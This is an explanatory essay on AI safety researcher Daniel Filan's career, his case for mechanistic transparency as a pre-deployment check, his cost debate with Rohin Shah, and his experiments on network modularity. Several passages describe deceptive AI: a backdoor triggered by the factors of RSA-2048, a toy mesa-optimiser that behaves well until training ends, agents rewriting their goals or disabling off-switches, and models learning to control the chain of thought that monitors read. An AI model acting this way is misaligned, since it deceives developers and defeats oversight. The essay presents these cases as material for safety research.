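# Daniel Filan's views on AI risk, alignment difficulty and research priorities

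## Who Daniel Filan is and where he has stated his views

Daniel Filan is an AI safety researcher and the host of AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast. AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of an existential catastrophe, which Filan defines on the podcast's website as "permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's future potential". Extinction fits that definition, as does a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, even if few people died while it took power. A disaster that killed millions but left the survivors able to rebuild probably does not.

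Filan has worked in the field for about ten years, first in university research and later in supporting other researchers and assessing the risks of AI systems. He has interviewed dozens of people who work in it, but has published much less about his own views. His fullest known statement of them is a post from 2020. The sources since then are mostly short comments and remarks he made while interviewing others.

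### Theory under Hutter, then a doctorate at CHAI

Filan was introduced to existential risk from AI by a friend, Buck Shlegeris, who is now a fellow safety researcher. Shlegeris also introduced him to LessWrong, an online forum where people had long discussed that risk. Filan thanks him for both in the acknowledgements of his doctoral dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), along with Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays shaped the forum. Marcus Hutter, a theorist of idealised learning agents, was Filan's undergraduate honours adviser and the first person to supervise him on an AI research project.

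Filan co-wrote two papers with Marcus Hutter in 2016. The first, also with Jan Leike, is listed in ML Anthology's bibliography *Hutter, Marcus*. It covers speed priors, which are rules that give more weight to hypotheses a computer can work out quickly. The second, also with Tom Everitt and Mayank Daswani, bears directly on safety. It deals with an AI that can edit its own source code and might give itself easier goals.

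A cleaning robot that scores one point for each clean room might be able to rewrite its code to score ten points for sitting still. It would favour the rewrite if it counted the points it would collect afterwards, but would reject it if it used its current scoring rule, because a robot that sits still cleans nothing. CHAI's *Spotlights*, a set of student profiles, summarises the general result that an agent will not modify itself if and only if it anticipates the consequences and evaluates the future with its current goals. This is only partly good news, because an agent that protects its current goals will also protect mistaken ones.

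In theoretical AI safety work, researchers define an agent mathematically and prove how it must behave, without building it. Such a proof covers every agent that meets the definition, including agents far more capable than any that exist, but it cannot show whether a real system meets the definition.

In 2016 Filan began a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, under Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). CHAI studies how to build AI systems that act on what people want, even when people cannot say exactly what that is. In one CHAI result from those years, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and his advisers showed that a robot able to disable its own off-switch is more likely to let a human turn it off if it is uncertain how valuable the possible outcomes are.

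Work like this is part of alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. As a second-year student, Filan was comparing alignment with an older problem in economics. An employer wants a worker to do the job well but can only pay for what the contract specifies, and the worker may have other interests. According to CHAI, he suspected that solutions to one problem might carry over to the other.

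For his dissertation, he turned from proofs about imagined agents to experiments on neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and passes a new number on. During training, a computer sets the weights by running the network on many examples, measuring how wrong its outputs are, and changing the weights slightly to reduce the error. During deployment, which comes after training, people use the network on inputs that may be unlike any of the training examples.

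Filan says he wants to look inside networks because of the gap between the two. Networks are flexible enough to pursue many different goals competently, and two networks can behave identically on every training example but differently in a richer environment. Researchers have produced mild cases of this by training agents to reach an object that was always in the same place. When they moved the object, the agents still went to the old place. In the extreme case, for which Filan cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an agent performs its assigned task well throughout training because it must do so to be released, then pursues a goal of its own once it is in use. This can happen even if nobody made an error in the tests. In both cases the training results look fine, so more of them would not expose the problem.

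Interpretability researchers try to find out what a network computes by examining its internals. Filan's dissertation describes two ways of thinking about those internals, both taken from a standard textbook. In the first, the layers detect things that people would recognise, starting with edges, then corners and contours, then parts of objects, and finally whole objects. The researcher's job is then to work out which feature each part of the network represents. In the second, the network is like a computer program that runs in several steps. Some of its internal numbers may then correspond to nothing in the input image and only track how far the calculation has got, as a counter does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer a network's computations, tend towards the second view, and most of Filan's doctoral research did too. He finished his doctorate in the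 spring of 2024, with Russell as chair of his committee.

### AXRP, MATS and METR

Filan started the podcast while he was still a student. CHAI's *Daniel Filan Launches AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2021) dates the launch to December 2020 and describes a format in which he interviews the author of a paper and discusses how the work might reduce existential risk from AI. The first three guests, Adam Gleave, Rohin Shah and Andrew Critch, were all colleagues from CHAI. Later episodes cover a much wider range of topics, including suing AI companies, AI-enabled coups and the game theory of programs that can read each other's code. In September 2026 a podcast directory's entry for Filan's *AXRP* listed 63 episodes. Some are short extras, including a series that Filan (2025) recorded at the Bay Area Alignment Workshop, which the research organisation FAR.AI runs. He also hosts The Filan Cabinet,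 which he describes in *About* as interviews on whatever topics interest him.

By September 2024 he was working for MATS (ML Alignment, Transparency, and Security), which Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 414* describes as a research fellowship for people who want to enter AI alignment, interpretability, security or governance. His title there was Senior Research Manager. MATS's *Fred Bruford*, a profile of another research manager, suggests that the job involves giving fellows technical guidance and coaching, which is closer to supervision than to running one's own experiments.

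He then moved to METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do and what dangers could follow. An earlier version of METR's *Daniel Filan* lists him as a member of technical staff working on risk assessment, and the later version lists him as "Former Technical Staff". Neither version gives dates. He was still at METR when he recorded the podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), but he has since left, according to an editorial note in the transcript, which is dated 3 August 2026. Neither METR's page nor AXRP's website names a new employer, and his known current work is the podcast.

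Much of METR's output is empirical safety work, which involves running tests on existing AI systems. A typical example is a research note METR published in April 2026. Many current models write out their working, called a "chain of thought", before they answer, and people who monitor the models read it for signs of trouble. That check becomes less reliable if a model can control what it writes there. METR's researchers gave four models a small amount of extra training in following instructions about their chain of thought, then tested them on different kinds of task. On average, the rate at which the models managed to control their working rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. No proof could have supplied this measurement of actual models, but it does not settle what a more capable model would do. Theorists and interpretability researchers hope to make progress on that question.

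### Telling his views from his questions

Filan's own posts and comments are the best evidence of what he thinks, because he chose the subject and the wording. He writes as "DanielFilan" on LessWrong and on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. He has written fewer essays than you might expect from his long record, and his recent LessWrong posts are mostly AXRP transcripts, with occasional exceptions such as a January 2025 piece on how MATS selects its mentors. Some opinions appear only in *DanielFilan's Shortform Feed*, a page for remarks he considers too slight for a full post. One is a draft on why he likes legal liability for "AI doom". It should be treated with some caution as evidence of his views, because he posted it partly to learn what was wrong with it.

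Interviews in which someone else questions him would be nearly as useful, but these are hard to find. He has also given talks. CHAI (2018) mentions that he presented his views on AI safety at a summer programme for early-career researchers that year, but the notice does not describe them.

That leaves the AXRP transcripts, which are by far the largest body of his recorded speech and the easiest to misread. His conversation with Eli Lifland shows why. Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems become superhuman during 2027. In the ending its writers considered more likely, those systems kill almost everyone in 2030. About 24 minutes in, Filan notes that everyone dies in the likelier ending and comments, "That's pretty scary". He says of the date, "I think to a lot of people, that will seem pretty soon", and then asks, "So what's the driver of that prediction?"

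The question doesn't show whether Filan accepts the prediction, because an interviewer has to ask it either way. The two sentences before it do express his own views. In the first, he says he finds the scenario frightening, which a person can do while thinking it improbable. The second, which begins with "I think", gives his view of other people's reactions and doesn't include his own date for superhuman AI.

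Filan's questions are easy to recognise, but his restatements of a guest's position are harder to tell apart from his own views. He likes to check his understanding by putting the guest's position into his own words, sometimes at length. Early in the same interview, he lists the respects in which the scenario is "somewhat reasonable", from the date of superhuman AI to the number of strange events along the way. He is describing Lifland's opinions, since he opens by asking whether he is right about what Lifland's team thinks and ends with "Is that roughly fair?", but out of context the passage reads like an endorsement. A sentence is evidence of Filan's belief when he commits himself to it, for example by saying "I think" or raising his own objection, and the surrounding lines show that he is not speaking for his guest.

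An invitation to appear on AXRP also doesn't mean that Filan agrees with the guest. In February 2026 he released an interview with Guive Assadi, who argues that AI systems with property rights would come to depend on the property system and so would not kill or rob humans. Six months later he interviewed Lifland, who presented a scenario in which AI systems kill nearly everybody. Filan is unlikely to believe both accounts. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he used his own podcast to expand on the point that being on podcasts is often a poor proxy for trustworthiness.

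Filan's views also need to be separated from those of his employers. In the Lifland interview, he warned listeners that he worked at METR, that he was not on the team behind the measurements he and Lifland were about to discuss, and that nothing he said indicated what anyone at METR thought, "including me". The last two words are presumably a joke, but he added at once that the disclaimer mattered. Likewise, a METR report gives METR's findings, and Filan's job there does not make its conclusions his personal opinions. An endorsement in his own name does count as his view, even when he has a stake in the matter. When he advertised the MATS fellowship to his listeners in AXRP's *New Patreon tiers + MATS applications* (2024), he wrote "I work for MATS, so am not totally neutral", and then that he genuinely thought it was a great programme.

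## 2018 to 2020: the case for understanding AI systems before they are deployed

In 2020, Filan observed that most people with a view on how to do alignment research start with a blueprint for an aligned AI system and try to make it work. He had no blueprint of his own and no favourite among other people's. In that year's post, *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, he proposed studying whatever systems get built, closely enough that nobody releases a dangerous one, and he called this understanding a "filter". He still expected somebody else to work out how to build an aligned system, and his kind of research would then show the builders whether they had succeeded. Part of the attraction was that the research would be useful whichever method they chose, as long as they trained neural networks in roughly the modern way.

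### What he assumed about future AI

Filan assumed that powerful AI systems would be something like today's neural networks, with a very large number of weights. Because training sets the weights automatically, developers can have a working system without knowing how it works.

He also assumed that training would not guarantee good behaviour in deployment. He counted any strong argument as a guarantee, not only a mathematical proof. He pictured a system trained in simulated situations, and he doubted that any simulation would cover what the system met later. For example, nobody could simulate every situation the chief executive of Amazon might face. A deployed system also changes the world around it, and may bring about situations unlike those in its training. People may learn from its predictions or look for ways to exploit it.

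Some things cannot appear in training. Filan's example is the two large prime factors of RSA-2048, a number 2,048 binary digits long that a security company published as a challenge to codebreakers. In 2020 nobody could work out these factors, so nobody could show them to a system in training. Filan expected that they would eventually become known, and a deployed system might then come across them.

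A network could do its job properly until it receives two numbers that multiply to make RSA-2048, and then do something harmful. Multiplication is easy, so the network can recognise the real factors and ignore fakes. Its developers could test it for years and see only good behaviour. They could train a second AI to search for inputs that make the network misbehave, a technique called adversarial training, but the search would fail because finding the bad input means factoring the number. If they could read the network's algorithm, they might find the check for the factors and the separate course of action attached to it. Even that could be difficult, since a network could carry out the check in a very convoluted way, and working out whether two circuits compute the same function takes a lot of computation in general.

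The example is contrived, but there is a reason a network might behave like this. Training is a search for weights that score well. A mesa-optimiser is a trained network that runs its own search for actions or plans that score well by some internal standard, which may differ from the one its developers used. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a toy case in which an agent crosses a small grid five times. Its developers want it to reach corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. The first two runs are training, and if the agent goes to B in either of them, the developers' procedure changes its goal to A. An agent that heads for B at once therefore gets there only once, while an agent that goes to A in both training runs can then go to B three times.

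An agent that understood all this would behave perfectly until training ended. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and describe their work as speculative. Their toy agent knows when training ends, but a real one would have to infer it. Seeing the factors of RSA-2048 would be an unusually reliable clue that training had ended, because no developer in 2020 could have computed them to include in the training data.

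Finally, Filan assumed that if developers can easily check whether a system would have disastrous consequences, they will do so, and they will not deploy a system that fails the check. His reason was that catastrophes are usually bad for most people. The check therefore only has to be informative to developers, which makes it easier to build than one the general public could use.

This assumption is modest because it covers only an easy check with a clear answer. When a reader asked whether the filter could catch every unsafe system, Filan imagined tools that return "OK", "dangerous" or "don't know", and said the question was how often the result would have to be "don't know". His post does not discuss what a developer racing competitors would do with a "don't know" result.

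### The danger he wanted to catch

Filan mainly wanted developers to be able to find out whether a system has the cognitive ability to cause human extinction and whether it might try to. He focused on developers who mean well but are mistaken about what they have built. He set aside research groups that behave badly on purpose and cases in which several groups release systems that are harmful only in combination, although he thought that understanding each system might reveal how they would interact.

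They need the answer before the system can do any harm, because nobody can learn from an extinction after it has happened. Filan called this a "zero-shot" judgement. In the comments he admitted that he was treating "before deployment" and "before the system can cause a catastrophe" as the same moment, though they may not be. He was imagining a system trained without an internet connection or a screen that a person is watching. He left it to others to work out when a system gains access to something dangerous.

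The post contains no estimate of how likely such a catastrophe is. Filan wrote in the comments in 2020 that his research would address "medium-to-high-probability risks", but added that he was not arguing for this there because he thought the arguments were better made elsewhere.

### Getting the algorithm out of the network

The check Filan had in mind depends on what he called mechanistic transparency. He had set out the idea two years earlier in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, which CHAI announced in *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018). He wanted tools that turn a trained network into something like pseudocode, a readable outline of a program. Developers could read it without running the system.

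The outline might use large steps such as "sort" or "detect cats". Each of these would have its own outline in smaller steps, and so on down to pieces of the network that a person could understand with pen and paper within an hour. Filan set two main conditions. First, the outline has to be faithful, meaning that putting the pieces back together gives the original network or something very close to it. He thought that if the match is not exact, developers should deploy the reconstructed version, since that is the one they understand. Second, the steps have to mean something to a reader. Splitting a 256-layer image classifier into "the first 128 layers" and "the last 128 layers" would be faithful but would not explain how the network classifies images.

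With such an outline, developers could look for a routine meant to deceive people. This is different from asking a system to explain a particular decision. A reader of the 2020 post compared a human chess player, who explains that she moved her queen to be more aggressive, with a program that reports how many moves it compared and the scoring rule it used. Filan thought the human's answer was more likely to reveal mistakes about chess, while the program's answer was more likely to reveal mistakes in how it thinks. He also thought the program's answer would carry over better to other positions, which matters most when the worry is about untested situations.

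In January 2023, Filan added an apology to the 2018 post for not making clear that conversations with Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, had probably influenced it.

In a short post, *Verification and Transparency*, Filan compared transparency tools with verification, which software engineers use to prove things about a program without running it. In verification, the user states a property and a program tries to prove or disprove it. Transparency tools give the user something to study, such as source code, from which she can establish many properties, including some she thinks of only while reading. This helps when she cannot list in advance everything that might be wrong with a system.

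Filan wanted the tools to use algorithms that people already trust. He ruled out using machine learning to extract or interpret the outline unless somebody had already made the learned system transparent and verified it. Otherwise, developers would be relying on one network they did not understand to check another. He allowed for working in stages, with verified systems helping people examine the next ones.

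He did not expect ordinary training to produce networks that anyone could read. The programmer Wei Dai had put the worry vividly in a comment on the 2018 post, predicting that the pseudocode for a human-level AI would be "spaghetti code written by a superintelligence". Filan's answer was regularisation, which means adding a penalty to the quantity that training tries to make small:

total = error + λ × penalty

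Here the penalty measures how hard the network is to understand, and λ sets how much that matters relative to accuracy. Training then favours networks that are both accurate and easy to understand. A computer has to recalculate the penalty repeatedly as the weights change, which is one reason to want a simple mathematical measure. Filan tried to find one in his experiments on modular networks.

He hoped that this would reduce performance little or not at all, and cited three papers in support. One showed that training can still find good solutions when researchers confine a network's weights to a small part of the range of possible settings. Another argued that many different models perform about equally well on a given task, so some of them might be interpretable. In the third, researchers penalised models during training so that small decision trees could represent them. When questioned,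 Filan agreed that none of these was very convincing on its own and that the decision-tree method did not work especially well. He thought the best evidence was a series of articles called "circuits", in which Olah and others traced how parts of an image classifier work, but he did not find even that totally compelling.

### Why he thought interpretability needs theory

A developer whose tools give her an accurate outline of her network still has to know what to look for in it. Filan thought this knowledge would come partly from agent foundations, by which he meant a theory of what agents should look like and which facts about their structure could lead to unwanted behaviour. His examples included research on mesa-optimisers and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising the average value of some score. He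 wanted developers to be able to look at a network and tell how far it is an agent and which parts work like beliefs or preferences.

Understanding AI systems before they are deployed requires definitions, and the obvious ones fail. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), Filan considered the idea that a system optimises something if there is much more of that thing than there would be if the system did not exist or did something random. By that definition, a bottle cap optimises the amount of water in the bottle, since the water would spill or evaporate without it. But a cap is only a rigid object, and any optimising was done by whoever designed it. Filan credits the example to Abram Demski.

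Filan himself pointed out that one version of the definition excludes the cap, because a cap is easier to describe as a rigid object than as an optimiser. So he added the example of his liver, which is complicated and hard to describe. Under the definition, his liver optimises his bank balance, because he would die and stop earning money if it failed, and it is hard to think of anything it could do that would make him much richer.

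The definition can also miss real optimisers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go while Shin Jinseo, one of the world's best players, stands unnoticed behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or vanishes. Removing Filan would improve his side's chances, even though he is clearly trying to win.

Filan concluded that a good definition of an optimiser has to refer to what goes on inside the system. Hubinger and colleagues used his bottle cap example to make the same point at the start of their paper. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through options for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. This definition excludes the bottle cap, but an automatic check would need a formal specification of optimisation, which they acknowledge nobody had.

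In the 2020 post Filan turned the point into a general rule about definitions:

- A structural definition refers only to facts that are easy to find out about a system before it runs.
- A performance-based definition refers to facts that people can learn once the system starts running, when it could already be dangerous.
- A subjective definition refers to what an observer believes or wants regarding the system, which is not easy to measure.

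Only a structural definition allows a zero-shot check. As an example of a definition that fails, Filan cites a research paper that defines an agent as a system whose behaviour people can't usefully predict mechanically but can predict by assuming that it comes close to optimising some goal. This definition is subjective, because what counts as a useful prediction depends on who is predicting, and performance-based, because it depends on how the system behaves. Filan had also argued in 2018 that anyone who has the source code can compute the behaviour mechanically, so the definition fails in the case where developers want to use it.

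It is easy to make a subjective definition structural. For example, "X is a Y if you are scared of it" can become "X is a Y if the nearest human says they are scared of it". But the new definition doesn't help that human decide whether to be scared, which is why they wanted a definition.

A better way is available when a definition depends only on beliefs. Researchers can work out which circumstances would justify a rational observer in holding the belief, and then look for those circumstances. Filan's model for this is temperature, which physicists can define as

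T = ∂E/∂S, with volume and number of particles held fixed,

where E is a system's energy and S is its entropy. Filan classes this as subjective. He doesn't explain why, but on one common view entropy measures how much an observer does not know about the exact state of the particles. Anyone can also put a thermometer in contact with the system, wait for the two to settle, and read off the number. For a rational observer, the two methods agree for almost all systems. Filan was in effect asking theorists for a thermometer for agency, which would measure a network's structure and give the verdict that a well-informed observer ought to reach.

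Such an instrument is possible only if agency is a real property of systems. One commenter on the bottle-cap post argued that optimisers exist only in the minds of people who do not understand how a thing works. Filan replied that he could fully understand and reproduce a system running UCB, a standard algorithm for choosing between options with uncertain rewards, and it would still seem to him to be optimising. In a later review of the post, he said his research was based on the worldview "that agency is a mechanical fact about the workings of a system". He added that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet produced the definition he had asked for.

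*The ground of optimization* may be the closest attempt. It defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a small set of target states, even when disturbed. The article presents this as a solution to Filan's difficult cases, and Filan thinks it handles the Go example well. But because the definition depends on what a system tends to do, developers could apply it to an unfamiliar network only by running the network or if they could already predict its behaviour, so it does not by itself provide a zero-shot check.

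Filan expected theory and transparency research to guide each other. Theorists would identify the information that transparency tools need to extract and the problems that certain kinds of training might cause. People using the tools would find problems in real networks for the theorists to explain.

### The objections he raised himself

Filan ended the post with a list of criticisms and did not claim to have answered them all. The most basic is that transparency may be impossible. Extracting some of the information developers need might take more than polynomial time, meaning that the time needed would grow too fast with the size of the network for any method to be useful on large ones. Filan left this open. In the comments he called mechanistic transparency "quite difficult to achieve but not impossible", and argued that nobody really knew how difficult, because few people had tried.

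He was similarly uncertain about whether theorists can define the terms they need. People had long struggled to define "optimisation" and "belief" satisfactorily in terms of computation, and he thought philosophers had not settled which physical systems carry out which computations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) later made a broader case for bringing philosophers into the field. Filan saw reason for optimism because mathematicians had already made progress on related ideas, such as probability and utility, which suggested to him that intelligence has a fairly simple mathematical core. He added that this view might be a bias from having "grown up" academically in Marcus Hutter's lab.

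Filan firmly rejected the suggestion that developers could do without a zero-shot check by starting with weak systems, making them gradually more powerful, and stopping to fix each problem as it appears. He replied that somebody will eventually use a system of a given power for the first time, and its problems may not resemble those of the system before it. He thought it plausible that a system slightly smarter than humanity would be much more dangerous than one slightly less smart. If so, a long record of fixing small problems would be poor evidence about the next system. His reply depends on such a jump in danger, which he did not try to prove.

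Another suggestion was to change AI training so that it does provide guarantees. The leading candidate was debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges who is right. Filan thought debate would need transparency tools, because a debater must be able to tell when its opponent is being deceitful. He said similarly that in adversarial training, an AI good enough at finding another system's failures would need to see a good deal of how that system works. He also thought that inspecting a system's reasoning during training was not enough, since the system might reason differently in a different environment.

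He conceded more to the remaining criticisms. His approach relies on future AI looking much like current machine learning, and he thought a general theory of how to make systems transparent would reduce that dependence. He also agreed that everyone with a stake in a system should be able to understand it, not just its developers, but he did not know how to achieve that without first making the system transparent to the developers. His list did not include the effort needed to understand systems this well, which was Rohin Shah's main criticism in the comments.

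## 2020 to 2021: the dispute over cost and the experiments on modular networks

Rohin Shah objected to *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* because he thought it would take too many resources to understand a finished network completely. Shah was a doctoral student at CHAI who also wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly publication on the field, according to the introduction to his talk *What's been happening in AI alignment?*. He thought research like Filan's was useful and wanted more people to do it, but he doubted that using it as Filan's "filter" on finished systems would prevent a catastrophe.

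### What it costs to understand a network

Shah expected the problem to get worse as networks grew. At best, a network would divide neatly into modules, and one twice as large would take twice as much work to understand. He thought the work would probably grow faster than the network, because people would struggle to identify the modules even if they existed.

At first he guessed that an understood system would cost 100 times as much as one that nobody understood, even if Filan's research succeeded. Filan agreed that this was probably too expensive, but said the figure was too high if it came from OpenAI's work on image recognition. Shah replied that he had made it up, and that an estimate based on that work would be much higher. Training a network to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, cost about $50. Chris Olah and his colleagues had spent perhaps ten person-years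 trying to understand one such network, at about $250,000 a year each:

10 × $250,000 = $2,500,000

$2,500,000 ÷ $50 = 50,000

Shah then considered what might lower the ratio. He thought that including researchers' time in the training cost would at most halve it, that including trial runs would also at most halve it, and that including the cost of collecting data might divide it by ten. With all three adjustments, the ratio is still 1,250.

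Filan's general point was that few people had tried. Among his other replies, he argued that the first attempt is a poor guide to later ones, since Olah's team had learned a lot about what to look for. Shah had already accepted that future attempts would probably take less work.

Filan also argued that training costs grow faster than networks do. Each step of training takes longer in a larger network, and a larger network probably needs more steps. He made a rough estimate from a paper on language models, in which a model's error falls in proportion to C^−0.05 when only the training cost C limits it, and to N^−0.08 when only the number of weights N does. If the two can be equated, which Filan said was not at all obvious, then

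C^0.05 = N^0.08, so C = N^1.6.

Shah called this a reasonable estimate. It helps Filan's case, but Shah's ratio falls only slowly as networks grow. If the work of understanding a network grows in proportion to its size, a network 1,000 times as large would cost 1,000 times as much to understand and about 63,000 times as much to train, and the ratio would fall from 50,000 to about 800. The network would have to be about 30,000 times as large for the ratio to reach 100, which Filan had already called too expensive. Shah also doubted that the work would grow only in proportion to size.

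Shah also said that he didn't understand how a laptop works at this level of detail, even though he had trained in computer science and people had designed laptops to be understandable. Filan replied that no single person had to. A laptop company has people who understand each subsystem and people who understand how the subsystems fit together, and he thought the developers of a neural network could divide the work the same way. Shah dropped the example, which he had meant only to illustrate how hard the task is.

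Another reader pointed out that engineers had come to understand laptops by building them over many years. Shah agreed that developers could understand a network if they built it from small modules and studied each one before using it in a larger one, but he thought this would make them uncompetitive. He understood Filan to be proposing the harder task of training the whole network at once and then working out what it did, as if a laptop had fallen from the sky before anyone had made one. As a compromise, he suggested that developers train a moderately capable system, study its modules and use them in the next system.

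Shah's remaining worries would apply even if the work took few resources. A system more capable than people may use concepts that people don't have. Filan could see no way around this, though he hoped that people would be able to use the new concepts elsewhere. Shah also expected any simplified description of a module to leave out details that might matter. Filan proposed retraining each module to fit its description more closely. He hoped that if developers did this separately for each module, the remaining errors would worsen the system's performance but would not combine into a catastrophe. Shah suspected that good simplified descriptions might not exist, in which case retraining would not work very well.

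### Whether intelligence has a simple core

A reader raised Wei Dai's "spaghetti code" prediction and asked Filan why he expected training to find anything simpler. Filan answered that he had some ideas for steering training towards simple networks, and again pointed out that few people had looked for solutions. He also said he believed that intelligence has a simple mathematical core, and cited AIXI, Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, as one sign of progress towards finding it. He did not claim that every intelligent system contains this core, so a particular trained network could still be a mess even if the core exists.

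The reader objected that the simple theories take far too much computation to use. On this view, understanding a real intelligent machine mostly means understanding the shortcuts that make it fast enough. Filan replied that shortcuts can have a mathematical core too, as they often do in the study of algorithms, and that people need to understand only the machines they build. He also expected planning to be easier to understand than image recognition, because it seemed more likely to involve crisp algorithms. If so, Shah had based his estimate on an unusually difficult case.

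### Where Filan and Shah agreed

Filan said he wouldn't be very excited about his approach if its cost were necessarily prohibitive. He also agreed that if the work of understanding a network grew faster than the network itself, it would become a growing share of the total cost, and he gave this as his reason for studying how to make networks modular. He wrote that this research was "doing OK" and "not obviously doomed".

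Shah in turn listed ways the research could help even if nobody ever fully understood a powerful system. Researchers could train a weak system they expected to be deceptive and show from its internals that it was, which would be more convincing than its behaviour alone. They could train small models and check whether these learned a forbidden kind of reasoning. Partial insights might also improve other alignment methods. Filan said these points made sense. He rejected only Shah's suggestion that the research could make it easier to pass a law requiring large systems to be transparent. He thought small improvements to a very expensive method would hardly affect the law's chances.

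### Measuring how modular a network is

Filan's experiments addressed the first step, which was to find out whether ordinary networks have modules at all. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated each network as a set of neurons joined by connections, and took the size of each weight, ignoring its sign, as the strength of the connection. They then divided the neurons into clusters and calculated the normalised cut, or n-cut:

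n-cut = sum over all clusters of (strength of connections leaving the cluster ÷ total connection strength of its neurons)

A low n-cut means most of the connection strength stays inside the clusters. Anyone with the weights can calculate it without running the network, so it meets Filan's requirement for a structural definition.

For example, a network might have two inputs, A and B, and two outputs, C and D. The connections A–C and B–D have strength 4, and A–D and B–C have strength 1, so each neuron's connections have a total strength of 5. If the clusters are {A, C} and {B, D}, each has a total of 10, of which 2 leaves the cluster, so the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. Dividing by the number of clusters gives 0.2, which means that on average 20% of a cluster's connection strength leads outside it.

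Some sets of weights give a low n-cut in almost any arrangement, so Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and calculated the n-cut of each shuffled network. In the small example, one shuffle gives both connections from A a strength of 4 and both from B a strength of 1. The best division into two clusters then has an n-cut of about 1.1, so the original arrangement was much more modular than its weights alone would suggest.

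The real networks had hundreds or thousands of neurons, and the researchers used a standard approximate method to divide each network into 12 clusters of neurons. They tested fully connected networks, in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, and convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image. They also tested training with dropout, which switches off neurons at random, and with pruning, which removes weights, in this case 90% of them. The table gives averages over five networks for each kind of training.

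| Network and task | Training | N-cut | Average n-cut when shuffled | Networks with a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | Dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
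| Small convolutional, handwritten digits | Pruning | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| Larger convolutional, small colour photographs | Pruning | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| Larger convolutional, small colour photographs | Dropout and pruning | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

The fully connected networks were consistently more modular than their shuffles, especially with dropout and pruning. Results for the convolutional networks were mixed, and the larger network without dropout was much less modular than its shuffles. The researchers also examined six well-known networks that others had trained on ImageNet. Each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffles, but some of the differences were tiny, such as 4.125 against 4.185 for ResNet-50.

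Even the clearest of these results shows only weak modularity. An n-cut of 8.35 with 12 clusters means that about 70% of a typical cluster's connection strength leads outside it, compared with about 77% in the shuffled networks. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), described the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". A developer studying one cluster at a time would have to track a great deal of input from the others.

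The modest structure seems to come from learning. When Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 random images with random labels, the networks learned nothing, and after pruning they were no more modular than the same networks with their weights shuffled. With only 3,000 such images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels and were more modular than their shuffled versions.

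The researchers then tried to make networks more modular by adding a penalty to training, as Filan had proposed in 2020. The penalty was based on quantities that are small when a network nearly separates into pieces. In small networks with pruning, the average n-cut fell from 7.11 to 5.51, but accuracy on new images fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Without pruning, the penalty didn't reduce accuracy, but only one network in ten was more modular than all its shuffled versions.

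A simpler method worked better. Before training, they randomly assigned each neuron to one of ten groups, strengthened the connections within groups and weakened those between them. In fully connected networks with pruning, this lowered the n-cut to 5.75, compared with 9.20 for the shuffles, without reducing accuracy. The method had much less effect in convolutional networks. These experiments give some support to Filan's hope that developers could make networks more modular with little loss of performance, but only for small networks that classified simple images.

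### Whether the clusters do distinct jobs

Shah had warned that a property with a neat mathematical definition might be easy to train for without making a network easier to understand. A low n-cut could be such a property, because strongly connected neurons need not do anything a person would recognise as a single job. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) looked for evidence that clustered neurons do share a job by comparing the part of each cluster within one layer with random groups of the same size from that layer.

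First they disabled each cluster and measured how much accuracy the network lost. More clusters were unusually important than chance would predict. But the typical cluster wasn't unusually important in every network, and in some networks the average cluster mattered less than a random group.

Next they generated an image for each group of neurons that excited the group as strongly as possible. If one image can strongly excite a whole group, the neurons in it probably respond to related things. The clusters generally did better than random groups on this test. But disabling a cluster did not usually harm the recognition of some classes much more than others, so there was little sign that clusters specialized in particular classes, such as cats.

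Hod and colleagues described their method as a way to screen for groups worth studying, and acknowledged that it does not identify what a group does or how groups relate to each other. The method could save researchers time in deciding where to look, but most of the work in Shah's estimate would remain.

### The Go challenge

In *Challenge*, posted on 11 May 2021, Filan proposed a more direct test of understanding. He challenged people to know everything that the best Go program knows about Go. The best publicly available one was KataGo. Anyone who succeeded should be able to predict how the program would respond to a new strategy without testing it, and to write a new program that played just like the original without copying its weights. They would also have to keep up as better programs appeared, though Filan offered a "silver medal" for understanding a program that had since been surpassed.

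He chose Go partly because a Go program has to plan, while most interpretability research at the time dealt with image recognition. The challenge would test his belief that planning is easier to understand. He also thought success could be dangerous, because people might learn how to build highly capable AI without neural networks. He asked anyone who worked this out not to build such AI or tell the wider world.

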